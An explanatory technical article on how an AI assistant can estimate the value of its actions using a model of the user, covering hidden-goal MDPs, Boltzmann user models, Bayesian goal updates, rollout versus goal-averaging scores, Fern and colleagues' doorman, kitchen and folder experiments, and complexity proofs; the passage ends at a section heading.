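# How an AI assistant can estimate the value of its actions from a model of the user

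## The value of an assistant's action when the user acts next

An AI assistant working on a task with a person may open a folder, complete a line of code, fetch an ingredient or ask a question, and the person acts after each of these actions. Much of an action's worth depends on the person's next turn and the turns after it. A shortcut to a folder saves the user effort if they wanted that folder, but otherwise they have to find their way back. A question helps only if the assistant uses the answer. The *value* of an action is the expected total cost or reward of taking it now and continuing from there.

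Estimating this value requires a *user model* (or *user policy*), which gives the probability of each user action in each situation, for each goal the user might have. Researchers in AI planning, robotics and human-computer interaction have built assistants around such models. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this planning approach with mixed-initiative systems, an older family of interfaces in which the program chooses when to step in. Those systems also weigh expected benefits and drawbacks, but only the immediate ones. An assistant that plans further ahead can accept a slightly worse result now, for instance to gather information, in return for a benefit several steps later.

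### States, turns and a hidden goal

The usual mathematical starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes someone acting repeatedly in an uncertain world. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, and a reward function that gives the gain or loss from each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

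In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and acts on the history of those observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to POMDPs and became a standard introduction.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, adapted the POMDP to assistants. In their version, the hidden-goal MDP, the user begins each episode by choosing a goal from a finite set, such as dishes to cook or folders to reach. The user and assistant then alternate single actions, and doing nothing counts as an action. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does. Only the goal is hidden, and it stays the same until the episode ends.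 All rewards are the user's, so the two have no conflict of interest. The user's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and it need not be good.

Fern and colleagues regarded strict alternation and the memoryless user as simplifications that others could relax. The need for a list of goals is harder to remove. Their methods require the list in advance, and they had no way to learn it from observation because goals, unlike clicks, don't appear on the screen.

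Later work keeps this structure but changes which facts about the user are hidden from the assistant. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant knows the user's destination in a navigation task but must infer from their moves how quickly they forget what they have seen. It learned to intervene rarely with simulated users who had good memories. *IntentRL* (2026) describes a language-model agent that asks clarifying questions before another program carries out a long research task. The hidden state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed throughout the dialogue, and each of the agent's actions is a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds the user's workload and interruptibility to the hidden variables, but requires the system to verify what the user has authorized rather than infer it from behavior.

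### The near-optimal user

A user model has to turn a goal into probabilities of actions. The most common choice is the Boltzmann user, who picks better actions more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value to the user of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available to the user. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the user favors actions with higher Q. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that β = 0 gives uniformly random choices, and that the choices approach perfect ones as β grows.

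Suppose a user can make one of two clicks, and the worse one makes the path one click longer. If β is about 0.41 per click, the user makes the better choice with probability 0.6. If β is 2 per click, the probability is 0.88.

Fern and colleagues computed Q by deleting the assistant's actions from the MDP and solving it for a user working alone. Their modeled user is therefore oblivious to the assistant, and never waits for help or clicks on something as a hint. They justified assuming that users act near-optimally by noting that people find the tasks they had in mind, such as moving through a directory tree, tedious but not difficult. They also used the formula only as a first guess, which their assistant corrected as it recorded a particular user's actions.

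*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more general argument for the Boltzmann formula. It assumes only that the reward of a person's choice is, on average, within some margin of the best available. The probability distribution with the greatest entropy under this assumption is given by the Boltzmann formula, and a wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

People's mistakes are often systematic, so random noise around the best choice cannot account for all of them, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues. Someone who never notices a link in the sidebar will miss it however many clicks it would save, whereas a Boltzmann user misses it less often the more clicks it would save. *Human irrationality* gives separate models for several such biases, including short-sightedness, loss aversion and the illusion of control.

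Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested how well simulated players of the building game Minecraft predict real ones. They used cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. On people building alone, a model that approximates Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23, and the best model trained to imitate recorded players scored 1.89. The Boltzmann model also finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while the human subjects finished 25%. Part of the gap in prediction error may therefore come from the simulated player being too good at building, and a lower β might have reduced that part.

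### Updating the belief about the goal

The *goal belief* is the set of probabilities that the assistant assigns to the user's possible goals, given what it has seen. Each user action changes it by Bayes' rule:

new P(g) = P(a | s, g) · old P(g) / Z

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have taken the observed action. It then divides each product by Z, the sum of the products over all goals, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

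Suppose a user is looking for a file in folder A or folder B, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. The user makes a click that has probability 0.6 if the goal is A and 0.4 if it is B. Multiplying each folder's starting probability by the click's probability gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B. Dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives the assistant's new belief of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A second click with the same probabilities would raise A to 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69.

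The strength of the evidence depends on the user model as much as on the click. If the assistant had assumed the sharper user, with β = 2, and the alternative click was better under goal B, the first click would already have raised the probability of goal A to 0.88. An assistant that overestimates its user's precision becomes confident too early. A click that is equally likely under both goals does not change these probabilities, and neither does the assistant's own action. A goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the user does, so an incomplete list of goals is a serious problem.

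The rule also applies when the assistant can't see the user's action directly, or when the action isn't a step toward the goal. If the assistant sees only the resulting change in the world, Fern and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the user actions that could have produced it. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behavior as choices from a set of options, some of them implicit. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it keep running, and the robot can update on the choice with the same formula. The inference can go wrong if the designer misjudges which options the person had in mind.

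### From two agents to one

The user and the assistant both make decisions, so their interaction is naturally described as a game. An *assistance game* is a cooperative game in which both share a reward that only the user knows at the start. Because neither policy is fixed in advance, the planner has to find a pair of policies that work well together. This is extremely hard to compute in general. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that it is NEXP-hard for games in which both sides may also see only part of the world.

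A fixed user model removes one of the decision-makers. The remaining task is to find a *best response*, the assistant policy that does best against that one model. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this task is equivalent to solving a POMDP for the assistant alone. The construction treats the user as part of the environment:

1. The state of the POMDP is the visible state of the world together with the user's hidden goal.
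2. The assistant acts, and the world changes.
3. The user model, given the new state and the hidden goal, supplies the probability of each user action, and the world changes again.
4. The assistant observes the user's action and the resulting state, and updates its goal belief.

To the assistant, steps 2 and 3 form a single random transition. Because only the goal is hidden, the visible state and the goal belief together contain everything in the history that matters for the next decision. The value of an action can then be defined exactly and recursively as the expected immediate cost plus the average, over everything the user might do next, of the value of the assistant's best action at the resulting belief.

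The reduction holds only while the user model stays fixed. Gori and colleagues point out that when the user's policy changes, so do the assistant's transition probabilities, and the usual guarantees for MDP algorithms no longer apply. A single-agent model also cannot represent strategic adaptation, so users who anticipate the assistant must be modeled differently.

Even with a fixed user, the exact calculation soon becomes very large. Fern and colleagues ran one of their tests on a grid of 49 squares with doors between them. The assistant has 5 actions, since it can open one of four doors or do nothing. The user has 9, since they can open a door in any of four directions, move in any of four directions, or pick something up. One action by each gives 45 combinations, so ten turns give 45^10, or about 3.4 × 10^16, branches. A computer checking a billion branches a second would take about 13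 months.

The grid has only 245 states, so an assistant that knew the goal could compute the best action for each state once and look it up. Because the goal is hidden, the best door to open from a given square depends on the earlier moves. POMDP solvers avoid much of the brute-force enumeration, but Fern and colleagues found them too slow for an assistant whose user model changes as it learns. Even this restricted kind of POMDP is provably hard to solve in the worst case.

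### A folder example with exact values

A problem with only two assistant turns is small enough to solve by hand. The user has made the first click described above, so the goal belief is 0.6 for folder A and 0.4 for folder B. Working alone, they need 6 more clicks. The assistant has two turns left and can make one jump, which takes the user straight to the neighborhood of a folder. A jump leaves 2 clicks if it was toward the right folder and 8 if it was toward the wrong one. On its first turn the assistant can jump, ask or wait:

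- If it jumps to A, the expected cost is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 clicks. Jumping to B would cost 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6.
- Asking costs the user the effort of 2 clicks and reveals the goal. The assistant then uses its second turn to jump to the right folder, which leaves 2 clicks. The total is 4 whichever answer the user gives.
- If it waits, the user makes one click. That click is common to both goals, so the belief remains at 0.6 and 0.4. A jump afterwards still leaves 2 or 8, so the best the assistant can then do is jump to A at an expected 4.4, for a total of 5.4. Leaving the user to finish alone would bring the total to 6, and a question on the last turn would come too late for a jump.

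| Assistant's action now | Best continuation | Expected cost in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Jump to the folder the user names | 4 |
| Jump to A | User finishes from there | 4.4 |
| Wait | Jump to A on the second turn | 5.4 |

Asking is best by 0.4 clicks, but this margin depends on the assistant's belief. If p is the probability of folder A, jumping there takes 8 − 6p clicks on average, which is fewer than the 4 for asking once p exceeds two thirds. The assistant should therefore jump at 0.69, its belief after two informative clicks, and at 0.88, its belief if it took the user to be very precise. If the user was in fact the less precise one, for whom the right belief is 0.6, that jump would take 4.4 clicks on average, compared with 4 for asking.

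Each value in the table rests on two predictions. One is about the user, either that their next click will be common to both goals or that they will need 8 clicks to recover from a wrong jump. The other is about the assistant. Asking comes to 4 only because the assistant will act on the answer, and waiting comes to 5.4 only because the assistant will still be unsure at its second turn. The exact recursion works out both predictions together, but it takes more computation than most real tasks allow. Any method that uses less computation needs its own way to predict what the user will do next and what the assistant will do later.

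## Simulating the user after each candidate action, 2007 to 2014

Early assistants avoided the exact calculation either by considering only the present moment or by finishing all the planning before anyone used them. Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, took the first approach. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a program that watched people work in Excel and estimated the probability that they needed each kind of help. A pause after a burst of activity or a search through several menus raised the probability that the user would welcome assistance. Older events counted for less, and experts set a half-life for some of them, measured in user actions. The program was meant to choose the help with the highest expected utility for the user, given what it had observed. A descendant of the program shipped in 1997 as the Office Assistant in Microsoft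 Office.

The Lumière team also tested how well people could do the same job. Experts in a separate room watched the screens of Excel users and typed advice to them. The experts were usually unsure what the users were trying to do, and bad advice did harm because users often took it seriously and began to try out the features it mentioned. The experts then concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. A program that updates its belief about the user's goal by Bayes' rule can make the same mistake if its user model ignores the effect of advice on the user's next action.

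COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, did plan ahead. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005), it can give one of 18 prompts (six steps at three levels of detail), wait, or call a caregiver. The goal is always clean hands. The system cannot directly observe how responsive the person is to prompts, and its camera readings of hand position can be wrong. Completing the task earns 300 points, reaching each new step earns 3, and each prompt subtracts 4 to 7. The planner therefore weighs prompting now against the chance that the person will manage without it.

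This POMDP has 50,181,120 states, and an approximate solution took 42.7 hours to compute. After that, the system only had to update its belief and look up the next action. The policy's timing of prompts depends on the person. If a prompt to dry their hands goes unanswered for two time steps, the system repeats it when the person is probably responsive and otherwise keeps waiting. In simulation the policy averaged 100.1 points over 60 steps, compared with 95.6 for a simpler policy that ignored responsiveness and treated the most likely state as certain. In a companion paper, Boger, Hoey and colleagues describe a version with no hidden variables and about 22 million states, which can also be planned entirely before installation.

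Planning in advance depends on a fixed user model. COACH's designers made responsiveness a hidden variable, so the system can infer that someone responds slowly, but it can't learn a habit they left out of the model. Fern and colleagues wanted an assistant that revised its whole user policy after every episode. Each revision changes the POMDP, so the old solution no longer applies.

Fern and colleagues' largest task was also too big for repeated planning. In it, the assistant recommends three folders at a time from a hierarchy of 226. The combinations of current folder and recommendations come to about 1.3 billion states, before counting the user's 226 possible goals. Fern and colleagues put the figure at 200 million, which does not match their formula. By comparison, they describe COACH as having only 1,280 states.

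### Scoring actions one goal at a time

The assistant of Fern and colleagues plans only for the situation it is in. After every user action it goes through the same steps:

1. It updates its goal belief from what the user just did.
2. For each action it could take, including doing nothing, it estimates the expected cost under each possible goal.
3. It averages those costs, weighting each goal by its probability.
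4. It takes the action with the lowest average.

The estimate in step 2 can come from planning or from simulation. If the assistant knew the goal, its problem would be an ordinary MDP in which each step consists of an assistant action and the user's reply. Solving that MDP gives the *known-goal value* Q_g(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for a user with goal g. *Goal averaging* weights these values by the goal belief:

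H(s, a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(s, a)

The sum runs over all goals g. The score is calculated as if the goal were uncertain now but known from the next turn on, so an action that only gathers information gets no credit. Many researchers call the method QMDP, the name Anthony Cassandra used in his 1998 doctoral thesis.

Known-goal values depend on the user policy, so whenever the assistant revises that policy, it has to solve one MDP per goal again, or at least repair the old solutions. Fern and colleagues tried two shortcuts to reduce this work. One, which they call Hd, calculates the values using a fixed default user policy, so the MDPs need to be solved only once and the assistant can then look up the answers.

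The other shortcut is the *user-only rollout*, or Hr. The assistant simulates one action of its own and then lets a simulated user finish the task alone:

Hr(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(g) · C(s′, g)

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the assistant's action, s′ is the state that follows, and C(s′, g) is the average cost of simulated runs in which a user with goal g finishes from s′ without help. If the action can lead to several states, the score averages over those as well. The published formula omits c, which makes no difference when the assistant's actions have zero cost.

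A rollout requires only a user policy from which to draw actions, so the assistant's MDP doesn't have to be solved first. The rollout can use a revised user policy as soon as one is available. It can also use the fixed default policy, and Fern and colleagues call rollouts with that policy Hd,r.

| Score | Help after the current action | User policy in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| H | Optimal, with the goal known | Revised after every episode |
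| Hd | Optimal, with the goal known | Fixed default |
| Hr | None | Revised after every episode |
| Hd,r | None | Fixed default |

In the folder example from the previous section, the assistant's belief about the goal is 0.6 for folder A and 0.4 for folder B. The user needs 6 more clicks alone, 2 after a right jump and 8 after a wrong one. A rollout scores waiting at 6 because the simulated user gets no help. It scores asking the question at 8 because the user spends 2 clicks' worth of effort answering, and then still needs 6 clicks to finish because the simulated assistant never acts on the answer. Jumping to A scores 4.4, the same as its exact value, so the assistant jumps.

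| Assistant's action now | Exact value | User-only rollout | Goal averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Jump to A | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Wait | 5.4 | 6 | 3 |

Goal averaging scores waiting at 3, counting one click by the user and then a jump to the right folder, as if the click would reveal the goal. The assistant therefore waits, but the click is common to both goals, so the belief stays at 0.6. The assistant then jumps to A one turn late, for a total of 5.4. The rollout does better, at 4.4, although asking would have been better still.

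Goal averaging does better than the rollout if the user's next click would reveal the folder they want. Waiting then takes 3 clicks, as goal averaging predicts. The rollout still predicts 6, so it chooses the jump, which takes 1.4 more clicks than waiting. Which method does better therefore depends on how quickly the user's actions reveal the goal. Fern and colleagues argued that in many tasks users reveal their goals quickly even if the assistant does nothing, so an assistant seldom needs to act just to gather information.

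### The improvement guarantee

Dynamic programming has a standard way of improving a policy. For each available action, the planner computes the expected cost of taking it once and then following the old policy, and it picks the cheapest. The user-only rollout applies this procedure to the assistant policy "never help". If the simulated user matches the real one, an assistant that chooses by rollout at every turn does at least as well, on average, as one that leaves the user alone:

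cost of choosing by rollout at every turn ≤ lowest rollout score now ≤ cost of never helping

The right-hand inequality holds because waiting is one of the candidates, and its score is the cost of never helping. The left-hand one holds because the score assumes that help stops after the current action. The assistant can still stop at the next turn, and it will do something else only if that has a lower score. The same argument applies to every later turn, so the expected total cannot rise above the score. In the folder example, the assistant jumps at a score of 4.4, and the user then needs 4.4 clicks on average. Without any help, the user would have needed 6.

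Each rollout score is also an upper bound on the best achievable cost of its action. An assistant could achieve the score by taking the action and then doing nothing, which requires no knowledge of the goal, and a better plan for the later turns could only lower the cost. Goal averaging doesn't give an upper bound, since its figure of 3 for waiting depends on knowledge that the assistant won't have.

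The bound can be very loose without affecting the choice. For example, a user might have to open five doors to reach a room, with an assistant that can open one door per turn. The rollout score counts only the doors the user opens. It is 4 for the right door, because the simulated user opens the remaining four alone, and 5 for a wrong door. If the assistant then opens the right door every turn, the user opens none. The estimate of 4 was far too high, but the assistant still chose correctly because it only needed the right door to have the lowest score.

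The guarantee holds only if the goal belief and the user policy are correct, the user reacts only to the current state and goal, and the assistant runs enough simulations for the averages to be accurate. Suppose a wrong jump leaves the user so lost that they need 13 clicks instead of 8. Jumping to A then takes an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 13 = 6.4 clicks, which is worse than the 6 needed without an assistant. The assistant would still choose the jump, because the simulated user always recovers in 8 clicks.

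Even with a perfect user model, a rollout undervalues any action whose benefit comes only through the assistant's later help. For example, it includes the drawbacks of asking a question but none of the benefit. It also undervalues a preparatory step that is useful to the assistant but not to a person working alone.

### Learning a particular user's habits

The simplest way to learn a user policy is to count the user's actions. At the end of an episode, the assistant knows which goal the user reached, so it can go back and record what the user did in each state on the way there. Given enough episodes, the share of times the user took an action in a given state with a given goal approaches its true probability. But the counts start at zero, and most combinations of state and goal come up rarely, so an assistant that relied on counts alone would be of little use at first.

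Fern and colleagues solved this problem by starting with imaginary counts. They compute the Boltzmann policy for a near-optimal user working alone, as the previous section described, and treat it as though the assistant had already watched α₀ actions in each state. In statistical terms this is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible user policies that is easy to update by adding counts. One way of turning the counts into a single estimate, the mean of the updated distribution, is:

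P(a | s, g) = (α₀ · B(a | s, g) + n(a, s, g)) / (α₀ + N(s, g))

B is the Boltzmann probability, n is the number of times the user has taken action a in state s with goal g, and N is the total number of actions the assistant has seen in that situation. A large α₀ makes the assistant slow to abandon its first guess.

Suppose two routes to a folder are equally short. The Boltzmann policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and with α₀ = 4 the assistant starts as though it had seen the user take each route twice. If the user then takes the left route six times in a row, its estimated probability rises to (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.8. Fern and colleagues mention that their method can pick up this kind of consistent preference among equally good actions.

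The Boltzmann values describe the environment, not the user, so they need computing only once for each application. Fern and colleagues started with an uninformative distribution over goals and suggested that later work could use data from other users.

The learned policy can include the user's reactions to help already given. In the doorman task below, the state records which door is open, so the assistant can learn that one student walks through any open door and another ignores it. It cannot learn that a student is waiting, hoping the assistant will open a door, unless the student habitually waits in particular states.

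### The doorman task

Fern and colleagues first tested the method on 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State University. In the doorman task, a student moves through the grid of 49 squares described earlier to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold. Each door closes again after one time step. Opening a door takes one of the student's actions unless the assistant opens it. Opening a wrong door does no harm, so the assistant has no reason to wait.

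The experimenters assigned the goals instead of letting the students choose. Fern and colleagues explained in a 2006 workshop paper that people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds partway through. Each trial began in the center square, and the program picked a goal and one of the two scores, Hr or Hd, at random. The student always acted before receiving any help.

With Hr, the students opened 339 doors themselves on trips that would have taken a perfect player 750 without help, an average saving of 55% per trip. With Hd, they opened 435 where a perfect player would have needed 882, an average saving of 51%. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%. One that knew the goal would have saved 78% rather than 100%, because the student always has to open the first door. The comparison with a perfect player probably understates the benefit, because real people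 working alone take some detours. No student played without the assistant, so the actual saving is unknown.

Some students always followed the same route to a given resource whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. In a survey afterwards, students said they liked that the assistant tolerated routes that were not the shortest. The data showed savings of around 50% even on those routes.

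The gap between Hr and Hd is small. In the 2006 paper's results for each student, Hr did better for 9 of the 12. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. Fern and colleagues also pointed out that Hr had a more accurate user model, since it used the revised policy while Hd kept the default one. The experiment therefore changed both how the assistant accounted for later help and how up to date its user model was.

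In this task, the treatment of later help should make little difference. The door closes after one step, a wrong door is harmless, and the assistant gets another turn whatever it does now. Future costs are therefore nearly the same for every door, unless an open door leads the student to change route. Both scores should mostly favor the door that the student is most likely to use next. The fresher user model is therefore a more plausible cause of the gap than the rollout, though it had little data to learn from. If the first door accounts for 22% of the cost, an average trip had four or five doors. Each student made about 30 trips, which is enough to learn how someone tends to leave the center square, but not how they behave in most of the other squares.

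Hr took 0.056 seconds per action and Hd took 0.002. Both were fast enough to use, but Hr was slower because it repeats its rollout simulations at every turn, while Hd mostly looks up stored values.

### The kitchen task

The kitchen task gives a fairer comparison. The students prepared dishes from eight recipes, with six ingredients on two shelves. They had to open a shelf before taking anything from it, and only one shelf could be open at a time. They could fetch the ingredients in any order but had to mix them before heating. The assistant could do everything except pour an ingredient into the bowl or put one back. It could take several actions in a row, and when it chose to do nothing, the student took a turn.

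If the assistant fetched an ingredient that the recipe did not need, the student had to return it to the shelf. There were too many states for the assistant to revise its user policy after each dish, so both methods, Hd and Hd,r, used the default policy. The only intended difference between them was how they treated later help.

The rollout method, Hd,r, saved students an average of 64% of their actions, compared with 54% for Hd. With Hd,r, the students needed 1,175 actions for dishes that would have taken 3,188 without help. With Hd, they needed 1,458 instead of 3,175. Both methods took 0.013 seconds per action. The experimenters noticed that the rollout assistant stepped in more readily, while the other waited until one recipe was much more probable than the rest. In 2007, Fern and colleagues wrote that they were still trying to understand why.

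A possible explanation follows from how the two scores are defined. Suppose fetching the flour saves the student one action if the recipe needs flour and adds one if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the recipe needs flour. In a rollout, the assistant gives no help after the current action, so it must fetch the flour now or never. Fetching therefore looks worthwhile whenever p is above one half.

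Under goal averaging, the assistant acts as if it will know the recipe on its next turn and can fetch the flour then if the student needs it. Fetching it now therefore saves an action only if the student would otherwise have fetched it in the meantime. If p is the probability that the recipe needs flour, and q is the probability that the student would fetch it in the meantime if so, fetching now saves p · q actions on average and wastes 1 − p. It looks worthwhile only when p exceeds 1 / (1 + q). If q is 0.25, the assistant waits until it is 80% sure that the recipe needs flour. If the student has something else to do first, such as pouring the sugar, q is close to zero and the assistant waits until it is nearly certain.

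Waiting helps if the student's next action reveals the recipe. This is less likely when recipes share ingredients, because opening a shelf or fetching a common ingredient is consistent with several dishes. An assistant that always expects to know the recipe on its next turn can then keep putting off help. The rollout makes the opposite error, which seems to have done less harm in this kitchen.

An earlier study supports this explanation. In the 2006 workshop paper, 12 students cooked from seven recipes with a rollout assistant and with an assistant that used a different approximation. To save computation, Fern and colleagues had replaced the second assistant's known-goal values with the values for a user acting optimally alone, so neither assistant's score included later help. The average saving was 41% with the rollout and 40% with the other method. The ten-point gap appeared only in the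 later study, where the other method's score included later help. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the recipes, so a direct test would need to compare all three scores on the same dishes.

### Looking further ahead

Fern and colleagues also combined their scores with a short search through possible futures. They used sparse sampling, an algorithm that Kearns, Mansour and Ng had published in 1999. To evaluate an action, the search draws a few possible continuations instead of listing them all. The depth d is the number of steps it looks ahead, and the width b is the number of continuations it draws for each action:

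1. Apply the assistant's action to the current state.
2. Draw a goal from the goal belief, and draw the user's next action from the user policy for that goal.
3. Update the goal belief on this simulated user action, as if the user had really taken it.
4. From the new state and belief, evaluate every assistant action in the same way and keep the best value. At the depth limit, use the rollout score instead.
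5. Do this b times and average the results, including the immediate costs.

The simulation uses the goal from step 2 to generate the user's behavior and calculate the immediate cost. The simulated assistant can't see this goal and, like the real one, has to infer it from the user's actions. The search can therefore identify when information will be useful. In the folder example, one step of lookahead is enough to find the value of asking. After either answer, jumping to the right folder has a cost of 2, and adding the cost of the question brings the total to 4. Jumping immediately has a cost of 4.4, so the assistant asks.

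Lookahead introduces its own errors when it uses few samples. A jump to folder B takes 5.6 clicks on average. But if the first click after a jump reveals whether it was right, a search of width 1 will estimate only 2 clicks in the 40% of cases where it samples B as the user's goal. More samples reduce this sampling error but take longer to compute. With k assistant actions, a search of depth d and width b has to compute k · (k · b)^d rollout scores. The doorman assistant has five actions, so it needs 125 scores for depth 2 and width 1, and 5,000 for depth 3 and width 2.

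Fern and colleagues ran these searches on simulated users to avoid tiring the students. They drew each simulated user's actions from policies they had learned from the students.

| Method, with simulated users | Doorman saving | Doorman seconds per action | Kitchen saving | Kitchen seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout only | 54.3% | 0.031 | 63.8% | 0.013 |
| Depth 2, width 1 | 58.8% | 0.097 | 62.8% | 0.054 |
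| Depth 2, width 2 | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.190 |
| Depth 3, width 1 | 60.0% | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.170 |
| Depth 3, width 2 | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 0.995 |

In the doorman task, the deepest search raised the saving by 8 percentage points but took 84 times as long as the rollout. In the kitchen task, it made no significant difference. Both searches of width 1 scored slightly below the plain rollout and both of width 2 slightly above it, but these differences are about one point, and the reported spread between trials is about 14.

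The doorman gains are also a best case. The search sampled the user's future actions from the same policy that controlled the simulated user, so its predictions had exactly the right probabilities. With a person, errors in the user model would affect every level of the search. Fern and colleagues said in 2007 that they did not know whether the search would still help with an approximate user model.

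Neither task tested the use lookahead is best suited to, because the assistant could not ask questions. It could learn about the goal only by watching the user, and it could do that regardless of which action it took. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to be enough to handle questions, but their experiments did not include questions.

### Recorded folder requests

The last test used records of real work. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built a folder predictor in 2006 for TaskTracer, a research project on desktop software. When someone opened or saved a file, the predictor recommended three folders and took the user to the first. The user needed no clicks if that folder was right, and one click to reach either of the others. The predictor learned from past file use, made its recommendations once per request, and considered only folders the user had visited and the folders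 above them.

Fern and colleagues applied Hd,r to 810 of these recorded requests and changed the predictor in two ways. Their assistant made new recommendations after every click, treating the click as evidence about the destination. It also gave every folder in the hierarchy some chance of being the goal:

P(f) = μ · P₀(f) + (1 − μ) / 226

P₀ is the probability from the original predictor, and μ is the share of the user's requests so far that went to a folder they had used before. If that share is 80%, the remaining 20% is spread evenly, so each folder gets at least 0.09%. Bayes' rule can multiply this small probability as the clicks come in.

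| Average clicks per request | One set of recommendations | New recommendations after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and those above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Revising the recommendations saved 0.03 clicks on its own and adding the missing folders saved 0.05, but the two together saved 0.14, probably because they depend on each other. Further clicks cannot lead the assistant to a destination that is not on its list of goals, and the assistant needs those clicks before it will recommend a destination listed with a tiny probability.

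Together, the two changes that Fern and colleagues made reduced the number of clicks by about 10%, or roughly 110 clicks over the 810 requests. Bao and colleagues had found that the standard Windows file dialog required 2.6 clicks on average. About nine tenths of the improvement over Windows therefore came from the original predictor's information about where people usually keep their files, and the rest came from the two changes.

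Fern and colleagues used real destinations but simulated the clicks. Their simulated user accepted a recommendation whenever it shortened the path, otherwise navigated perfectly, and spent no time reading the three suggestions, which could change after every click. In the Lumière study, Excel users stopped to read wrong advice, and it often misled them. The folder and doorman models assume that wrong help does the user no harm. Fern and colleagues also used this assumption when they proved how little a short-sighted assistant can lose.

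## When short-sighted help is nearly optimal: theory of 2010 to 2014

The assistants in the doorman and kitchen experiments were *myopic*, meaning they chose each action without considering what they could learn from it and use later. They still saved students more than half their work. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) offered an explanation in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. They proved that planning the best possible help is extremely hard in the worst case, but described a common kind of help for which a myopic assistant makes only a few mistakes.

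### Why exact planning is hard

A problem is in the class PSPACE if a computer can solve it, however long it takes, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI had proved a number of important theorems by November 2026 but had not settled P versus NP.

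Fern and Tadepalli asked how hard it is to decide whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. For POMDPs in general, this problem is PSPACE-complete. It is NP-complete, which is probably easier, when the outcome of every action is certain. In a hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees everything except the goal, which never changes. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete in this seemingly easier case, even when the outcome of every action is certain.

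Their proof turns logic puzzles into assistance problems. The puzzles are quantified Boolean formulas, such as:

for every x, there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)

This formula is true, because y can always take the opposite value to x. The two parts in brackets are its clauses. Deciding whether a long formula of this kind is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and Tadepalli translate it as follows:

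1. Each clause is a possible goal. The user picks one at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The user sets each "for every" variable by flipping a coin.
3. The assistant sets each "there is" variable when its turn comes in the formula.
4. Once all the variables have values, the reward is 1 if the user's clause is true and 0 if it is false.

If the formula is true, the assistant can always find values that make every clause true, so it can achieve an expected reward of 1. If the formula is false, then for any plan, some sequence of coin flips will leave at least one clause false. The user may have picked that clause, so the expected reward is below 1. Anyone who could tell whether an assistant can achieve an expected reward of 1 could therefore tell whether the formula is true.

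In the example, the assistant sees x, gives y the opposite value and always earns the reward. If the formula instead began "there is a y such that for every x", the assistant would have to choose y before seeing x. Making y true would guarantee the first clause, but the second would be true only if the coin made x false. The expected reward would then be 3/4, and making y false would give the same result.

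The coin flips do not depend on the goal, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal from them. It can see whether the hidden clause is true yet, but until then the user could have picked any clause that is still false. By the time the assistant learns more, it has no variables left to set. Fern and Tadepalli called such problems "quite pathological", since real users seldom behave like this. When people are heading for a folder, for example, their clicks usually provide some evidence of which one they want.

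The proof also concerns only the exact optimum. With 20 clauses and 10 coin flips, a false formula might reduce the best expected reward by only 1 part in 20,480. The proof therefore does not rule out an efficient assistant that is very nearly optimal.

When a planner must choose the user's policy as well as the assistant's, even a nearly optimal pair can be hard to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the user takes one action per round and the assistant responds with one. It proves that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward in the long run unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the user's policy were fixed and known, each round would be easy, because the assistant would only have to update its belief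 about the user's goal and choose the action with the highest expected reward.

### Help that the user can ignore

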